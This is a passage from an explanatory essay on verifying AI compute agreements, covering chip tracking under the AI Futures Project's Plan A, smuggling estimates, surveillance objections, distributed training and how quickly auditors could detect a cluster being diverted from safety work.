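| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Yes | Yes | Hard for a third party to check |

Using several methods should work much better than using one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. The methods might not be independent, because a government that falsified customs records could also choose the staff whom inspectors met. Intelligence gathering can begin without an agreement. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign compute, and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track sales of US chips.

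### Plan A's 98.5%

The AI Futures Project put a number on how many chips two rival states could find. Its Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the United States and China would track chips. (Alexander contributed some writing to the plan and has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology it needs.)

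The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. There are so few chip factories that inspectors from both countries could check that each one ships only to licensed customers. The governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia should lead to many of the others. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for these sites to take one or two years to prepare.

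The AI Futures Project estimates that this process would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to its cost.

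Evidence from chip smuggling suggests that 98.5% is a demanding target. Epoch AI estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted compute, with a range of 10% to 80%.

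On the central estimate, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. Even if inspectors already knew where every legally acquired chip was, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones to reach Plan A's figure. The Chinese government had no reason to help find smuggled chips under American export controls, but it would help under Plan A, and many of the chips may be in large data centres that satellites can see. However, the government might want to keep some of them hidden.

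The remaining 1.5% is still a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 1.5% would be 330,000. If each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that in practice, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about nine days. The AI Futures Project doesn't rule out hidden training, but it expects a hidden project to fall far behind the declared ones, which would have vastly more compute and would keep improving their models.

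The reassurance is therefore much weaker if the declared projects stop. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter proposes dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips, since physical objects are easier to control than research. A member of the AI Futures Project replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden GPUs would then matter more, because their operators could improve their algorithms ten- or a hundredfold during a long pause while nobody else made progress. The commenter is less worried, partly because most GPUs may fail after about five years, and puts the chance that espionage would uncover the hidden project above 70%. Neither side has much evidence for estimating that chance.

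Another objection is that researchers may discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough for a dangerous system. Supporters reply that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If they are wrong, tracking 98.5% of chips would give little protection. Alexander accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can be secure, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. He presents this as a reason to finish the plan's work within a few decades.

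### The surveillance objection

Several critics said tracking chips in this way would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". A later essay on the same blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, replies that the rules would apply to chip factories, their customers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

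The essay compares this with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and keep records. These controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not created a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. By the essay's guess, the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, because consumer devices contain nothing like an H100, which costs around $40,000.

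This is a good answer to the fear that governments would monitor everyone's computer, but a less complete answer to worries about government power. Under Plan A, software on the chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power, and they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. After 2030, the plan would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The essay describes this as a real loss of freedom.

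The search for the last few hidden chips would probably intrude on people more than the registry would. It could involve monitoring payments, encouraging employees to inform on their employers, and interviewing staff, perhaps with improved lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues think could be abused. Governments could do less of this if they tolerated a somewhat larger hidden stock. That seems sensible for a safety pledge, because a company that hid 3% of its compute instead of 1.5% would change its safety share by less than half a percentage point.

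### Many small sites

Someone could spread chips over many buildings to avoid detection by satellite, but training one model across distant sites is slow and difficult. According to the essay on surveillance, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could enlist that many devices in secret.

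These figures could change. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A's options would be to limit it with tradable permits or redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Better methods for training across sites would also make small data centres more useful.

Spreading a project across many sites makes each one less noticeable but gives inspectors more sites to find. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering each of 100 sites in a year, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site were 0.5%, that would fall to 39%. Both figures assume that the discoveries are independent. Finding one site would not necessarily lead inspectors to the rest.

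Research as a whole is easier to spread across sites than a single training run. A company can run thousands of small experiments, or thousands of copies of a finished model, in separate places because they don't need to exchange results every second. As Epoch AI's spending figures showed, final training runs use a small part of research compute. The limits on distributed training therefore help enforce a rule against large runs much more than a rule about the total compute used for capabilities research.

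Some chips in military equipment will stay outside any inspection system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political challenges for detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Those devices are poorly suited to training a frontier model, but a registry would have to list their chips as exempt, and inspectors would have to rely on the owner's count.

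### How long a switch takes

An operator can switch a declared cluster to a different use without moving any chips. The verifier then depends on the switching time, which is how long the operator needs to gain something important from the new use.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. If the operator diverted only a quarter of the cluster from safety work, the same run would take about 116 days.

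| Size of the run | All 100,000 chips | 25,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 28 hours | 6 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 days | 12 days | 58 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 116 days | 579 days |

Suppose the company reports its use of compute every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, and the auditor needs another week to check each report. If the switch happens on the first day of a reporting period, the auditor notices it after 21 days at the earliest. If the operator diverts a quarter of the cluster, it has done 18% of the 10²⁶ run by then, and governments have 95 days left to respond. If it diverts the whole cluster, it has done 73%, and they have eight days left. Two-week reports would therefore give useful warning of a partial diversion but little time to respond to a complete one.

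The same reports are too slow if a run of 10²⁵ operations already matters, because a quarter of the cluster can finish one in 12 days, before the company has to report anything. A run of that size could matter if it gave an existing model a dangerous new skill, or if better algorithms had made training more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and the compute needed halved every year. A quarter of the cluster would then need 116 days this year, 58 next year and 29 the year after. Even if reports were frequent enough at first, the agreement would have to require them more often as the training time fell.

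Continuous monitoring can detect a change of use far more quickly. If a monitor detected the change within an hour, a quarter of the cluster would have done at most 3.6 × 10²² operations, less than 0.4% of the 10²⁵-operation run. But power and telemetry signals would hardly change if a cluster switched from training models for safety research to training them for capabilities research.

To catch that switch quickly, a verifier would need frequent evidence about what the jobs compute. The operator could commit to the code and data for every job before starting it, and a sealed facility could examine a sample each day. If this exposed the diversion within two days, the quarter-cluster would have done about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations by then. The verifier would catch the 10²⁵-operation run before it finished, but a run of 10²⁴ operations would already be complete.

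Speed also doesn't help if the measurement is too imprecise. Diverting 5,000 chips would take 5% of the cluster, which is within the six-percentage-point error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve. Auditors might never detect the diversion from the reports, although those chips could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 58 days.

Late detection does less harm under a safety pledge than under an agreement between rival states. A company that diverted 25,000 chips for 21 days would take 12.6 million GPU-hours from its safety researchers. If the auditor then exposed the diversion, the company could give the researchers the same number of hours later, and much of the lost research could still be done in time unless the company had released a new model in the meantime. A rival state that had completed a secret training run would keep what it had learned even after being caught.

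### Making a switch slower

Limiting the links between chips, a kind of rule that Wasil and colleagues also mention, is one way to lengthen the switching time. It would slow training much more than inference. Suppose chips training a 70-billion-parameter model must exchange 140 gigabytes after every step, and each step takes ten seconds to compute. Then 10,000 steps would take about a day and a half at 50 gigabytes a second, but about 131 days at an eighth of a gigabyte a second.

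The real difference could be smaller, because engineers can design training to need less communication. The links within a server would also have to stay fast, since large models often need several chips to answer a single request. Restoring the removed links would take physical work that inspectors might notice, just as sending a converted bomber back to the workshop gave some warning.

Another possibility is to use chips that are poor at training, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that almost $18 billion worth of H20s are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* describes an order of more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. Together, these figures imply that one H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed.

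If the 100,000 chips in the example had 15% of their assumed speed, the 10²⁶ run would take about 193 days instead of 29. But an operator can make up for weak chips by buying more of them. With 1.3 million of these chips at the same utilisation, the run would take about 15 days. A rule that relies on chips being weak would therefore also need to limit their number.

Governments could also control which software may run. Kokotajlo wants companies to develop kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. The switching time would then include the time the operator needed to defeat or remove the restriction, which depends on how secure the hardware is. As with weak chips and slow links, this works best at sites that only serve customers. Safety researchers need to train models too, so governments would have to approve both the data and the software for each job on the researchers' cluster.

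Switching time also shrinks as the stock of chips grows. If the cluster in the example expanded tenfold during an agreement, its operator could complete the 10²⁶ run in 2.9 days. Kokotajlo expects that a race resumed after a failed agreement could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. If an agreement broke down, he would therefore have the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.
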